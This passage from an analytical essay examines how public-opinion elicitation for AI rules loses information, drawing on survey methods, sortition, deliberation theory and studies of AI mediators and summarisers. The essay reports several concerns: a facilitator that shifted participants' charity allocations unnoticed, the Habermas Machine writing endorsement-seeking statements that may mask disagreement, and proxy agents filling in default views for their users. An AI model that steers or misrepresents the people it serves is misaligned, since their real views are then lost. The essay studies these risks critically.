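A theorem called the *data processing inequality* sets a limit on repairs. It uses *mutual information*, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let U be what participants think, X the transcript of what they said, and Y a summary made from the transcript alone. As Polyanskiy and Wu (2015) state it in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, the mutual information between U and Y is never more than that between U and X:

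I(U;Y) ≤ I(U;X)

The summary can't contain more information about people's opinions than the transcript did, and rules drafted from the summary can't contain more than the summary did. For example, the summary might read "Participants valued honesty" whether they had asked for labels on guesses or for a ban on guessing. A drafter who sees only that sentence can't tell which they wanted. A capable model might write a rule about labelling guesses and happen to be right, but it would have written the same rule if the participants had asked for a ban.

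The theorem limits information, not accuracy. If a summary always overstates support by 5 points, a drafter who knows this can subtract 5 and get the right figure, because the bias destroyed no information. A cut-off or a vague paraphrase is harder to undo because different inputs lead to the same output.

The limit also applies only while a step sees only the previous step's output. Asking participants whether the draft reflects their views adds new information, as does going back to the transcripts. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) used 56 small text games with hidden rules to measure how much the second option can help.

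In one condition, a single AI agent played eight rounds and remembered everything. In another, eight agents played one round each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters, based on its own round and the note it had inherited. After eight rounds, the chain of agents had learned about as much as the single agent had after four. Liu then gave the writer of each note the full record of all earlier rounds and changed nothing else. Notes of the same length now recovered 70 to 82 per cent of the loss on the games where it was largest. For one model, the share of a game's rules stated in the notes rose from 24 to 47 per cent.

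Telling the writers to record their evidence or keep a structured ledger made little difference. Most of the loss came from writing summaries of summaries, and a smaller part from the length limit. The games test whether agents can work out a rule from scattered evidence, which is harder than reporting an explicit request, so the percentages may not apply to public consultation. The result is most relevant when a view shows up only across many conversations, because the first summary of each one might leave out the detail that connects them.

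Going back to the full transcripts could recover Dana's request if a summary had dropped it, but the transcripts wouldn't contain her request if nobody had recruited her.

### What "compound" can mean

Errors compound, in the way that interest does, only if the error already present makes the next increase larger. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) describes errors as compounding in AI pipelines without clear roles and checks, whose accuracy fell below that of one competent model. That drop in final accuracy doesn't show that the errors compounded in this sense, because errors that merely added up could also have produced it.

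| Pattern | Invented illustration, steps 1 to 4, in points | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear growth | Total error: 3, 6, 9, 12 | Each step adds about the same amount, however large the error it receives |
| Multiplication | One planted error: 3, 6, 12, 24 | An error planted early changes by a similar factor at each later step; for a minority's share, the odds do |
| Levelling off | Total error: 3, 4.5, 5.25, 5.6 | The total stops growing although further steps still make errors |
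| Damping | One planted error: 3, 1.5, 0.75, 0.4 | A planted error shrinks as it passes through later steps |
| Cancellation | Total error: 3, 6, 2, 0 | Steps err in opposite directions, and correcting one of them makes the final result worse |

Errors that build up in different ways can produce similar totals. Four independent random errors of 3 points produce typical running totals of 3, 4.2, 5.2 and 6 points, close to those in the levelling-off row. With further steps, the total from independent errors would keep growing, while the total in that row would never exceed 6 points, because each step halves the error it receives before adding 3 points of its own. Planting a known error and following it through the steps would distinguish the two cases, because it would stay the same size if the errors were independent and shrink in the levelling-off case.

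Polyanskiy and Wu describe a proof by Boyen and Koller that this kind of levelling off happens in certain tracking problems, where a computer keeps updating its estimate of something hidden. Each update shrinks the effect of past approximations, so their cumulative effect stays bounded. However, the computer receives new observations at every update, while a one-way elicitation chain receives none. A process that reduces the effect of old errors can also reduce the effect of the public's original opinions. Suppose that each step copies a yes-or-no opinion and gets it wrong 10 per cent of the time. The copy is right 90 per cent of the time after one step, 82 after two and about 70 after four. Accuracy eventually levels off at 50 per cent, when the copy gives no information about the original.

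Some errors drop out without anyone intending it. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 false figures in a chain of four AI agents that wrote financial reports. With no checks, 60.7 per cent of the figures reached the final report, so more than a third dropped out. When software compared the text with reliable figures after each handoff, only 16.2 per cent remained. A single check at the end left 58.4 per cent, but it could only flag errors, not correct them, so the comparison shows less about timing than Singh and Pawar suggest.

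Singh and Pawar also tested a formula that multiplies the shares of errors that escaped each of the three checks. It gives 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893, or 10.6 per cent, but the measured figure was 16.2 per cent. They attribute the gap to changes in how numbers were written. Their other figures suggest a larger problem, which is that the formula assumes the checks are independent. Independent checks with those escape rates would together have caught 89.4 per cent of the errors, but the actual checks caught 76.9 per cent, and the first alone caught 75.4 per cent. The second and third mostly caught errors the first had already found, so three checks of the same kind can catch few more errors than one.

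*Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested whether AI agents' success rate falls geometrically as tasks get longer, as it would if every step had the same independent chance of failing. One model succeeded on 75.8 per cent of short tasks, so its predicted success rate on tasks about four times as long was 0.758⁴, or 33 per cent. The actual rate was 22.2 per cent. The paper interprets this gap as a sign that one error makes the next more likely. But if a task succeeds only when every step does, concentrating the same number of errors in fewer attempts should raise the success rate above the prediction. A failure rate per step that rises with task length would explain the result better.

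The ten models' average fell from 76.3 per cent on short tasks to 50.5 per cent on long ones, where the same formula gives about 34, so it doesn't show faster decay. On the longest tasks it was 52.1 per cent. Averaging over unequal models makes the comparison less clear, but the pattern looks more like levelling off than compounding.

One possible reason is that most steps matter little. *Beyond Exponential Decay* argues that a few key decisions determine whether a long AI-written text is correct. If a text has 100 sentences, each with a 2 per cent chance of error, and any error ruins it, it has only a 13 per cent chance of being right. If only five of the sentences matter, the chance is 90 per cent. The reliability of an elicitation chain may likewise depend less on its number of steps than on a few choices, such as whom to recruit and where to put the cut-off.

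## Which errors begin with who is asked and what they are asked?

Recruiting people and writing questions are the best-understood steps of an elicitation chain, because every opinion survey includes them too. The *total survey error* framework, which survey researchers have developed since the 1940s, lists the ways an estimate can differ from the true figure for a population. The section *The total survey error framework* in the online textbook Bit by Bit sorts these into errors of representation, which depend on who answers, and errors of measurement, which depend on what organisers learn from the answers.

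| Error | How it arises | Example in an elicitation chain |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Some people have no chance of taking part | OpenAI's survey left out people who cannot read English |
| Sampling | A random draw differs from the population by chance | Another 1,000 people would have written different statements |
| Nonresponse | People decline an invitation or drop out | People who care about AI accept more often |
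| Specification | The question is about something other than what organisers need to know | A vote on "The AI should be honest" stands in for a view on labelling guesses |
| Measurement | An answer differs from what the person thinks | Dana agrees with a seed statement that is stricter than her own view |
| Processing | Someone alters the answer while editing or coding it | A moderator rewrites a statement, or a model summarises it |

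*Total survey error in practice* notes that reducing one error can increase another. For example, Anthropic screened for people familiar with AI, which kept out spam but made coverage worse.

In *Total survey error* (2010), Groves and Lyberg acknowledge that few surveys measure all these errors, because this is too demanding. They see the framework's lasting value in helping organisers balance errors against costs when planning a survey. The framework was built for statistics, such as the share of people who agree with a given sentence, but an elicitation chain also has to find out which sentences to ask about.

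### Why more participants do not cure selection

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error of any sample average is the product of three quantities:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population that answered, and σ is the standard deviation of opinion in the population, which is at most 0.5 for a yes-or-no question. The *data defect correlation*, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between whether a person's answer is in the data and what that answer is. If supporters and opponents are equally likely to be in the data, ρ is close to zero. The formula is exact however the organisers found their participants, as long as the recorded answers are true.

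Even a tiny correlation can cause a large error. Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for people saying they would vote for Donald Trump in 2016, meaning that his supporters were very slightly under-represented. If 1 per cent of eligible US voters, or about 2.3 million people, had answered a survey with that correlation, the result would have been off by 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. The usual margin of error for that many answers is less than 0.1 points. A truly random sample of about 400 people would have been just as accurate.

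Recruiting more participants in the same way doesn't correct a skewed sample. Suppose 30 per cent of adults want an AI to label its guesses, and these adults are twice as likely as others to volunteer. They will make up about 46 per cent of the volunteers, whether 1,000 or 100,000 people take part. In Meng's formula, the middle term shrinks as more people join, but ρ grows to match. The larger sample cuts the margin of error from 3 points to 0.3, so the organisers become more confident in a wrong figure.

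Vaccination records gave researchers a rare chance to check surveys against official counts. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with those counts. In May 2021, a survey that recruited through Facebook and received about 250,000 responses a week overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 points, reporting 70 per cent when the official figure was 53 per cent (*Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say*, Harvard Gazette, 2021). A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per round was 14 points too high. An Axios-Ipsos poll of only about 1,000 people, drawn from a panel recruited by post from a list of addresses, was about 4 points off.

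These figures fit Meng's formula. The Facebook survey's error is as large as the typical error of a random sample of nine people, even though it implies a ρ of only about 0.01.

Organisers often try to correct a skewed sample by *weighting*, or counting answers from under-represented groups more heavily. The Facebook survey did not weight by education, and people without a college degree remained under-represented by nearly 20 points. The Census Bureau weighted by education and race, but its estimate was still more than 10 points too high. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one round of the Axios–Ipsos poll by age and gender alone, to roughly imitate the Facebook survey's method. The poll's estimate was then 2 points too high, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey at the time, so weighting explains little of the difference between them.

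When a survey recruits in several stages, the first unrepresentative stage tends to do the most damage because it acts on the largest population. This is a worst case that assumes the biases do not cancel each other out.

Other countries had similar problems. In India, a Facebook-based survey with about 25,000 responses was off by 37 points on average, compared with 14 for a survey of about 2,700 people, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* reports a median error of 9.8 points across 34 German surveys. But small surveys are not always more accurate. Bradley and colleagues checked three more small or medium-sized US surveys, and two also missed the official figure.

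In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) defended the Facebook survey, which they had helped to design. They accepted that it overestimated vaccination, but said its purpose was to track trends and compare places. In early May 2021, its ranking of US states agreed well with the official one (rank correlation 0.8). They also objected that ρ mixes selection with other errors, such as people misreporting whether they had been vaccinated.

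Their point about rankings matters because some elicitation chains, including Anthropic's, keep the highest-ranked statements. If selection raised support for every statement by 5 points, the ranking would stay the same. But people who follow AI closely probably differ from the public more on some statements than on others, which would change the ranking.

### What quotas can and cannot fix

A citizens' assembly is a group of randomly selected people who discuss a policy question and make recommendations. Organisers usually invite thousands of people at random and then draw the assembly from those who volunteer, a process called *sortition*. Some groups, such as college graduates, are more likely to volunteer, so organisers set quotas, for example 19 to 21 women in an assembly of 40.

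Quotas conflict with another aim of sortition, giving everyone an equal chance of selection. If 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates volunteer, and the quotas call for five of each, each graduate has about a 6 per cent chance of a place, compared with 25 per cent for each non-graduate. With several quotas at once, a volunteer whose combination of traits is hard to fit within them may have almost no chance.

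Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, measured this in ten real pools of volunteers. In the largest, 1,727 people competed for 110 places, an average chance of 6.4 per cent. An algorithm then in wide use gave at least one of them a chance of no more than 0.03 per cent. Their own algorithm, LEXIMIN, makes the lowest chance as high as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. It gave everyone in that pool a chance of at least 2.6 per cent. But algorithms of this type choose from only a few possible assemblies. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) explains that, as a result, two volunteers might nearly always be selected together, or almost never.

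Fairer selection among volunteers still leaves out people who never volunteered. *The Good Council* (Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues, 2025) studied an Austrian assembly on wealth inequality that used an algorithm from Flanigan's team to choose 50 members. The members matched the population well on demographic traits, but they were more politically engaged than the public and more supportive of redistribution. *Reconsidering Diversity* (Talukder and Paulis) found that participants in Luxembourg, the UK and Poland were more interested in politics than the general population, whatever their social background. Politically engaged people also had different views on the topics under discussion. Volunteers can differ in personality too. *Representative Personalities?* (Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues, 2024) found that volunteers in another Austrian experiment were unrepresentative in how much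 control they believed they had over their own lives.

A selection algorithm can guarantee balance only on the traits that organisers put in the quotas, as *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) notes. Organisers can include opinions among those traits. *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026) describes a panel in Manchester with quotas for political views and concern about climate change. An AI consultation could set quotas for people's use of chatbots and their worries about AI, but its organisers would need reliable figures on both for the whole population.

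### Who votes and who sets the agenda

Selection causes a *voting error* when it distorts the measured support for a statement already on the list. It causes an *agenda error* when it distorts the list, for example because people who would have written a statement did not take part. Weighting can correct a voting error but not an agenda error.

In a hypothetical population, 40 per cent of adults rarely use chatbots. A representative sample of 1,000 would include 400 of these rare users, but the actual sample has 100 of them and 900 frequent users. Among rare users, 80 per cent support having the AI label its guesses, compared with 50 per cent of frequent users. One in 100 rare users would think to write "The AI should tell me how to reach a human", and no frequent user would.

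| | Representative sample | Actual participants | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured support for labelling guesses | 62% | 53% | 62% |
| Chance that anyone writes the statement about reaching a human | 98% | 63% | 63% |

Weighting counts each rare user as four people and each frequent user as two-thirds of a person, which restores the correct level of support. But the weighted result is only as precise as one from 500 equally weighted people. Weighting also works only if the rare users who took part think like those who did not.

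The second row comes from the chance that nobody writes the statement, which is 2 per cent with 400 rare users (0.99⁴⁰⁰) and 37 per cent with 100 (0.99¹⁰⁰). If nobody writes it, nobody can vote for it, so multiplying the votes by four doesn't help. The people who write statements may also be more self-selected than those who vote, since most participants in Gelauff's Polis conversations wrote none.

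A larger sample, by contrast, can improve the agenda even when it doesn't make the vote more accurate. Recruiting 4,000 people by the same route would leave the unweighted support at 53 per cent, but it would bring in 400 rare users, and the chance of getting their statement would rise to 98 per cent. Neither remedy works if a screen keeps rare users out altogether.

Agenda errors are also harder to notice. Organisers can compare participants' ages and education with official statistics, but there are no statistics on what absent people would have written. A missing statement may matter little if a similar one is on the list. Organisers can go back to under-represented groups and ask them open questions, but they would have to collect new data, whereas weighting only requires a new calculation.

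### How questions limit the answers

The form of a question can hide opinions even when the right people answer it. In 2020, the city of Austin, Texas, invited residents to redistribute its budget online. Gelauff and Goel (2024), in *Opinion Change or Differential Turnout*, report that participants could not cut any department's budget by more than 5 per cent. The combined result was a 3 per cent cut to police funding. Someone who wanted a 20 per cent cut could enter only 5 per cent, so the result cannot show how large a cut residents wanted.

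Timing mattered too, because police in Minneapolis killed George Floyd while the exercise was open. Responses rose from fewer than 100 a day to more than 1,000, and the new ones overwhelmingly favoured cutting police funding. The first exercise alone could not establish whether residents had changed their minds or different residents were responding. The demographics of the respondents did not explain the shift, and support for further cuts persisted in a second exercise a year later. Gelauff and Goel concluded that opinion had changed, although participants in both exercises had chosen to take part.

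A list of ready-made answers, like the ones OpenAI's participants ranked, can also create an agenda error. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, turned questions from Korean surveys into choices between two positions. On housing support, about a third of the original respondents had put building dedicated housing among their top two choices, but neither position mentioned it. Results from the two-position version would not show that this option was popular.

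### Simulated respondents

Jang and colleagues simplified these questions to test whether language models can stand in for the public. An organiser who had recruited too few older women might try to fill the gap cheaply by telling a model to answer as a 65-year-old woman from Busan.

The researchers gave 640 invented Korean personas eight policy questions from national surveys. The six models' answers differed from the real results by 23 to 31 points on average. Asking just two randomly chosen Koreans each question would give an average error of about 28 points. Using the original questionnaire did not eliminate the error for the main model, OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, and neither did adding a life story to each persona's demographic details.

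Weighting could not have fixed these results, because the personas also got the differences between groups wrong. In 110 comparisons where one group in the real survey was more supportive than another, GPT-6-sol's personas matched the direction in 49 and reversed it in 51. The personas were also too alike. Two personas of the same sex, age, education and region gave the same first and second choices about 46 per cent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for real people. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), whom Jang and colleagues cite, had already warned that models can understate the differences within identity groups.

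Models did better at comparing groups when Jang and colleagues built personas from the records of 498 people surveyed about two nuclear reactors. They usually identified which group was more in favour of resuming construction when the real difference was larger than 5 points. But the models' overall support ranged from 29 to 89 per cent, while support among the real participants was 57 per cent. The researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so other settings might give better results. On this evidence, using simulated respondents would replace selection bias with a bias that is often larger and varies by model.

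Models may be more useful for suggesting statements than for voting on them. In simulated discussions, they produced varied arguments on both sides, although Jang and colleagues could not check whether these matched real people's arguments. An organiser could ask a model to draft statements that a missing group might have written, then let real people, including members of that group, vote on them. A poor suggestion would waste a few votes, which is much less harmful than leaving out a good one. But a model that makes members of a group sound alike may be bad at guessing a statement that only one in 100 of them would write.

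## Does discussion correct earlier errors or add new ones?

Recruitment and questionnaires determine who takes part and what they can say. Discussion gives participants their first chance to correct an error themselves, for example by explaining an opinion that a yes-or-no vote oversimplified. But it also lets them influence one another, and any software that runs the conversation can influence them too.

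### What a vote leaves out

Suppose 100 people vote on whether an AI should never label its guesses or label every one. Their views fall on a scale from 0 ("never") to 10 ("every guess"). Fifty-one people are at 3, mildly against labels, and 49 are at 10. "Never" wins by 51 to 49.

If distance measures how unhappy a person is with a rule, total unhappiness is 51 × 3 + 49 × 10 = 643 under "never" and 51 × 7 = 357 under "every guess". The vote picked the rule with 1.8 times as much total unhappiness. A voting rule's metric distortion is the worst case of this ratio. For a majority vote between two options it is 3, and the example gets close to that if the 51 people move almost to the midpoint between the two rules but stay closer to "never".

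The ballots would look the same if those 51 people cared intensely, so no rule that always turns the same rankings into the same winner can have a metric distortion below 3. Rules that include a lottery can have a lower distortion, but not below 2.11.

In conversation, people can say how much they care. *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation* (Goel, Goyal and Munagala, 2025) models this. Organisers draw many small groups at random and give each group two options to compare. Each group picks the option with the smaller total distance from its members' positions, and the option that wins the most head-to-head contests wins overall. In the example, someone at 3 prefers "never" by 4 units and someone at 10 prefers "every guess" by 10, so one member at 10 outweighs two at 3. A group of three therefore picks "never" only if all its members come from the mild majority, which is true of 13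 per cent of groups. The other 87 per cent pick "every guess", the rule with the smaller total distance from everyone's positions.

In *Deliberation via Matching*, Munagala, Ye and Zhang (2026) pair up people who disagree. Each of the 49 pairs in the example would be 13 units from "never" and 7 from "every guess", so every pair would choose labels. Counting the pairs' choices alongside the individual votes would reverse the result.

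| Method | Metric distortion |
|---|---|
| Best fixed rule using rankings, no discussion | 3 |
| Best rule using only head-to-head votes, no discussion | Between 3.11 and 3.93 |
| Best rule with a lottery, no discussion | Between 2.11 and 2.74 |
| Random groups of two, lower total cost wins | At most 4.41 |
| Random groups of three, lower total cost wins | At most 2.78 |
| Random groups of four, each option's chance proportional to strength of feeling | At most 1.91 |
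| Matched pairs, two options | 2 |
| Matched pairs, any number of options | 3 |

The benefit of discussion depends on how groups are formed and how large they are. Random groups of two can do worse than the best rule without discussion, and matched pairs only equal that rule when there are many options. In theory, larger groups approach a perfect score of 1, but Goel and colleagues cite experiments in which people began to conform in groups of around five.

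### What the guarantees assume

Both models assume that group members honestly convey how strongly they feel and that the group acts on this. Goel and colleagues show that the bounds get worse as persuasion depends less on strength of feeling, so a group that defers to its most fluent speaker would lose some of the benefit.

The groups must also compare options that the organisers give them. Goel and colleagues describe a case in which each group instead picks its favourite from a long list. Each group has its own niche option, which everyone else dislikes but its members like very slightly more than a compromise everyone could accept. Each group reports its niche option, so nobody reports the compromise, and the metric distortion is back to 3. An organiser who asks 50 tables to write one rule each and then chooses among those rules runs this risk.

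If the participants are a random sample, only chance error remains, and it shrinks as more groups meet. A skewed sample is harder to correct. Suppose that the people who want labels rarely use chatbots, and a screening question cuts them from 49 per cent of the population to 15 per cent of the participants. Now 61 per cent of groups of three contain only people at 3, and "never" wins. It is also the better rule for the people present, with an average loss of 4.05 against 5.95. The groups behave exactly as the model assumes, but their discussion does not correct the recruitment error.

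Real discussions change people's preferences, sometimes in the direction of the existing skew, whereas Munagala and colleagues assume that preferences stay fixed. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) cites Cass Sunstein's finding that like-minded people become more extreme when they deliberate together, so discussion among them would enlarge a recruitment error. By contrast, *DeliberationBench* (2026) confirms an earlier result that deliberative polls, which give participants balanced briefing material, reduced partisan polarisation. It found no evidence that one-to-one conversations with a language model did the same.

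Group members also often fail to share what they know. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a hiring task. Each member saw some facts that the others did not, and only the combined facts pointed to the best candidate. Without help, 32.6 per cent of groups chose that candidate. This rose to 56.5 per cent when a language model, which did not know the answer, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and challenged early agreement.

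Members mentioned an average of only 2.3 of the six privately held facts about the best candidate when a facilitator addressed the whole group, compared with 1.7 without one. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right person, and facilitated groups were much more likely to vote unanimously. Part of the improvement may therefore come from more agreement rather than better use of the facts.

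### The Habermas Machine

The best-known attempt to automate this step is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. A team led by Google DeepMind, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the UK. Participants never talk to one another directly. The process for each question takes about 15 minutes:

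1. About five people each write a short private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements. Another predicts how each person would rank them, and a ranked-choice count of these predicted votes picks the drafts that participants will see.
3. Participants rank those drafts themselves and write critiques of the winner.
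4. The system drafts revised statements using the critiques, and participants rank these too.
5. Participants choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The predicted votes may add errors. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, warn that predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. A draft that such a person would have liked might then never reach the real vote. The researchers suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions.

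In 75 groups, one member acted as a mediator and wrote a statement to compete with the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they were not professionals. The preference also doesn't show that the machine's statements were more accurate. Outside raters found them clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

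Tessler and colleagues measured how minorities were treated by placing each text on a scale between agreeing and disagreeing with the proposal. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a matching weight of 0.29 in the first statements, which rose to 0.36 after the critiques. If weight works like a share, that is a retention ratio of about 1.4, which would over-represent minorities unless an earlier step had lost some of their views. The scale is also rough, since people's positions on it explained only 41 per cent of the variation in their own ratings of the proposal.

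Participants moved towards the majority, even though the statements moved towards the minority. The side that began as the majority gained members in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, and the minority gained in 20 to 26 per cent. In one set of experiments, the share of groups that all took the same side rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Seeing other people's opinions did not have this effect by itself, since agreement stayed the same in a comparison experiment where participants rated one another's opinions without any group statement.

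The team then ran the process with 200 people chosen to be representative of the UK. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change. Reporting the later asylum figure as opinion before discussion would present a minority view as a majority one.

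Tessler and colleagues also checked whether groups moved further when the machine's statements leaned towards one side. They estimated an effect in that direction, but it was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

### Agreement that may not be there

The developers trained the Habermas Machine to write statements that win endorsement. This training could reward statements that hide disagreement. Both sides of the dispute over labels might endorse "The AI should be open about uncertainty" and then disagree about every actual answer. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a related criticism by Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself did not think discussion should be steered towards consensus.

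The main reply is that participants can criticise a draft and vote against it. There is good evidence that the critiques matter. Participants preferred the revised statement to the original in 64 to 68 per cent of final choices. In a separate experiment, participants ranked revisions based on their critiques above drafts from a version of the machine that had not seen the critiques. Tessler and colleagues add that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. Developers could also prompt the machine to highlight disagreement, as *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out.

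In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) tested whether vagueness wins agreement. They asked simulated raters whether a statement would permit or prohibit a series of concrete cases, and treated disagreement among the raters as a sign of ambiguity. They applied this measure to Habermas Machine statements from groups with members on both sides of the issue. The more ambiguous statements drew fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more "slightly agree" and neutral ones, but disagreement with them barely changed, so vagueness seemed to weaken support without reducing opposition.

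In four Polis conversations, vaguer statements also did not reliably gain more support across opinion groups. The advantage of "The AI should be honest" over Dana's more specific request may therefore be smaller than the invented scores suggested. But the simulated raters' scores correlated only moderately with those of real people (0.48, in a single test on university speech rules). We also can't tell from this result whether any particular agreement is genuine. Asking participants to apply their final statement to a few hard cases would test that more directly.

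Critiques can correct a mediator only if participants notice what it has done. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people divided real money among charities after five-minute group chats. Using a language model as facilitator did not significantly increase agreement, but it shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred the facilitated chats, mainly because they felt more included, although participation was no more equal. The shifts came from an exploratory analysis, so they need replication. If they are real, people trusted the process more when the facilitator was influencing their decisions.

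Larger groups would make a mediator's work harder to check. Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge that seeking endorsement from thousands of people might produce short, bland statements. They propose dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and merging the results ten at a time until one statement remains. Participants could inspect the statements at every level. But if each merge uses only the statements from the level below, the process could lose information the way Liu's chain of note-writing agents did.

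### When AI representatives deliberate for people

Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, studied a public platform where AI agents take people's place in most of the discussion. Each user's agent interviews the user and keeps notes on their views. It then joins discussions, writes opinions on the user's behalf, proposes group statements and ranks the proposals. A ranked-choice count picks one consensus statement. By May 2026, the platform's 159 agents had submitted 2,404 opinions.

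Low and colleagues first examined representation, or how well users' views enter the system. Agents' opinions were more alike when written from notes alone (average similarity 0.745) than when written after an interview on the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people willing to sit through one may have more unusual views, so the interviews may not explain the whole difference. But the pattern is what one would expect if the models filled gaps in their notes with a default view.

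For aggregation, they compared ten ways of producing the consensus statement and concluded that representing everyone conflicts with being specific enough to act on. Two language models judged the results across ten discussions, and their ratings differed sharply. Asking a model for a specific statement produced the most actionable text. One judge rated this text as more representative of participants than a plain summary in 26 per cent of clear comparisons, and the other did so in 87 per cent. The second judge's figure for the platform's own method was only slightly higher, at 93 per cent. If the second judge's ratings are accurate, organisers could get much more specific statements with little loss of representation.

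Revision was the weakest part. Users can edit their agent's notes, opinions and rankings at any time, and a weekly email asks them to review something the agent did, but only 8 of the 91 users whose platform-hosted agents had submitted an opinion ever revised one. Correcting the notes changes only what the agent writes afterwards, so a user whose agent had made the same mistake in 20 discussions would have to find and fix all 20. The platform also places each new proposal in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents reconsider it, so some of the votes behind a consensus are default positions that no agent chose.

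The Habermas Machine's participants wrote critiques as a set part of each session, but Habermolt's users had to come back and look for mistakes. This difference weakens the argument that participants can always object.

Agents may also agree too easily. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, recreated 100 human discussions of a logic puzzle, giving each agent one participant's initial answer. In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, 51 per cent of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85 to 96 per cent of the agent groups, depending on the model's settings. Shao then reworded the puzzle so the models could not simply recall its well-known solution. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, 74 per cent of the agent groups agreed on a wrong answer. Habermolt's agents rank written proposals instead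 of chatting, so they may behave differently, but high agreement among agents is poor evidence that their users would agree.

### Ideas that disappear during an assembly

People lose track of ideas even when AI isn't involved. *An AI-Powered Framework for Analyzing Collective Idea Evolution in Deliberative Assemblies* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) describes a recorded three-day assembly in which 19 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) discussed how to make the campus more sustainable. The researchers used a language model to identify 488 suggestions in the transcripts. The students drafted 29 recommendations, and 16 reached the 80 per cent support needed to pass. When the researchers mapped all the suggestions by meaning, large areas of the map had no recommendation nearby.

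To find out why, they examined the 100 suggestions furthest in meaning from any recommendation. Of these, 54 were concrete proposals, and most of the rest were about general priorities or ways of making decisions. The researchers compared the 54 proposals with the recommendations by hand, and only 21 differed. After merging duplicates and keeping those that seemed feasible, they had 13 ideas the assembly had apparently missed. For example, of 15 suggestions about food, the recommendations already covered seven, and the other eight came down to three distinct ideas, such as using reusable tableware in dining halls.

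Poole-Dayan and colleagues concluded that most of the gaps were signs of healthy deliberation. Their comparison partly supports this, since many apparently missing suggestions were either already in the recommendations or too general to become one. It is weaker evidence that the students deliberately discarded ideas, because the researchers could not determine why most of the omitted ideas were left out.

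The history is clear for one proposal, a call for MIT to sell its fossil fuel investments. The students had backed it in a preliminary vote. An expert then told some of them that these investments were a tiny part of the university's funds. Seven students withdrew their support, four of them because they had changed their minds, and support fell below 80 per cent. At least one student still valued the idea in principle but had come to see it as a low priority. Someone who saw only the final list might think the students opposed it.

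The 13 missed ideas have no such explanation. The students might have forgotten them, decided they already had enough recommendations on a topic, or rejected them without saying so. The ideas came from 11 students and from every stage of the process, so the assembly does not seem to have ignored one person or forgotten only the early suggestions.

The count of 13 does not estimate everything that was lost, because the researchers did not examine the other 388 suggestions, which were closer in meaning to a recommendation. A measure of this kind might rate "label your guesses" as close to "never guess", so it could miss a suggestion whose meaning had changed. The researchers also decided themselves which ideas were feasible. They could have learned more by asking the 19 students whether they had meant to leave out the 13 ideas.

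## Whose views do AI-written summaries leave out?

Nineteen students can check a summary of their own assembly for omissions, but a national consultation produces more text than any participant could read. Some organisers therefore use language models to condense it, and later steps often work only from the summary. Two studies, an experiment with many models and an audit of a real government consultation, have looked closely at whose opinions a single round of AI summarising leaves out.

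### An experiment with 18 models

For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built the dataset DeliberationBank, which they revised in 2026. They collected 3,000 written opinions from people in the US, 300 on each of ten questions. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and five were open, such as how to improve tipping. Five models summarised the opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion on one of the questions and then rated a summary on criteria including representativeness, meaning how well it reflected their view.

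The researchers used these ratings to train a small model that predicts how a person with a given opinion would rate a given summary. They then used it to score summaries written by 18 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The average scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 3.4 to 4.0 on the five-point scale people had used.

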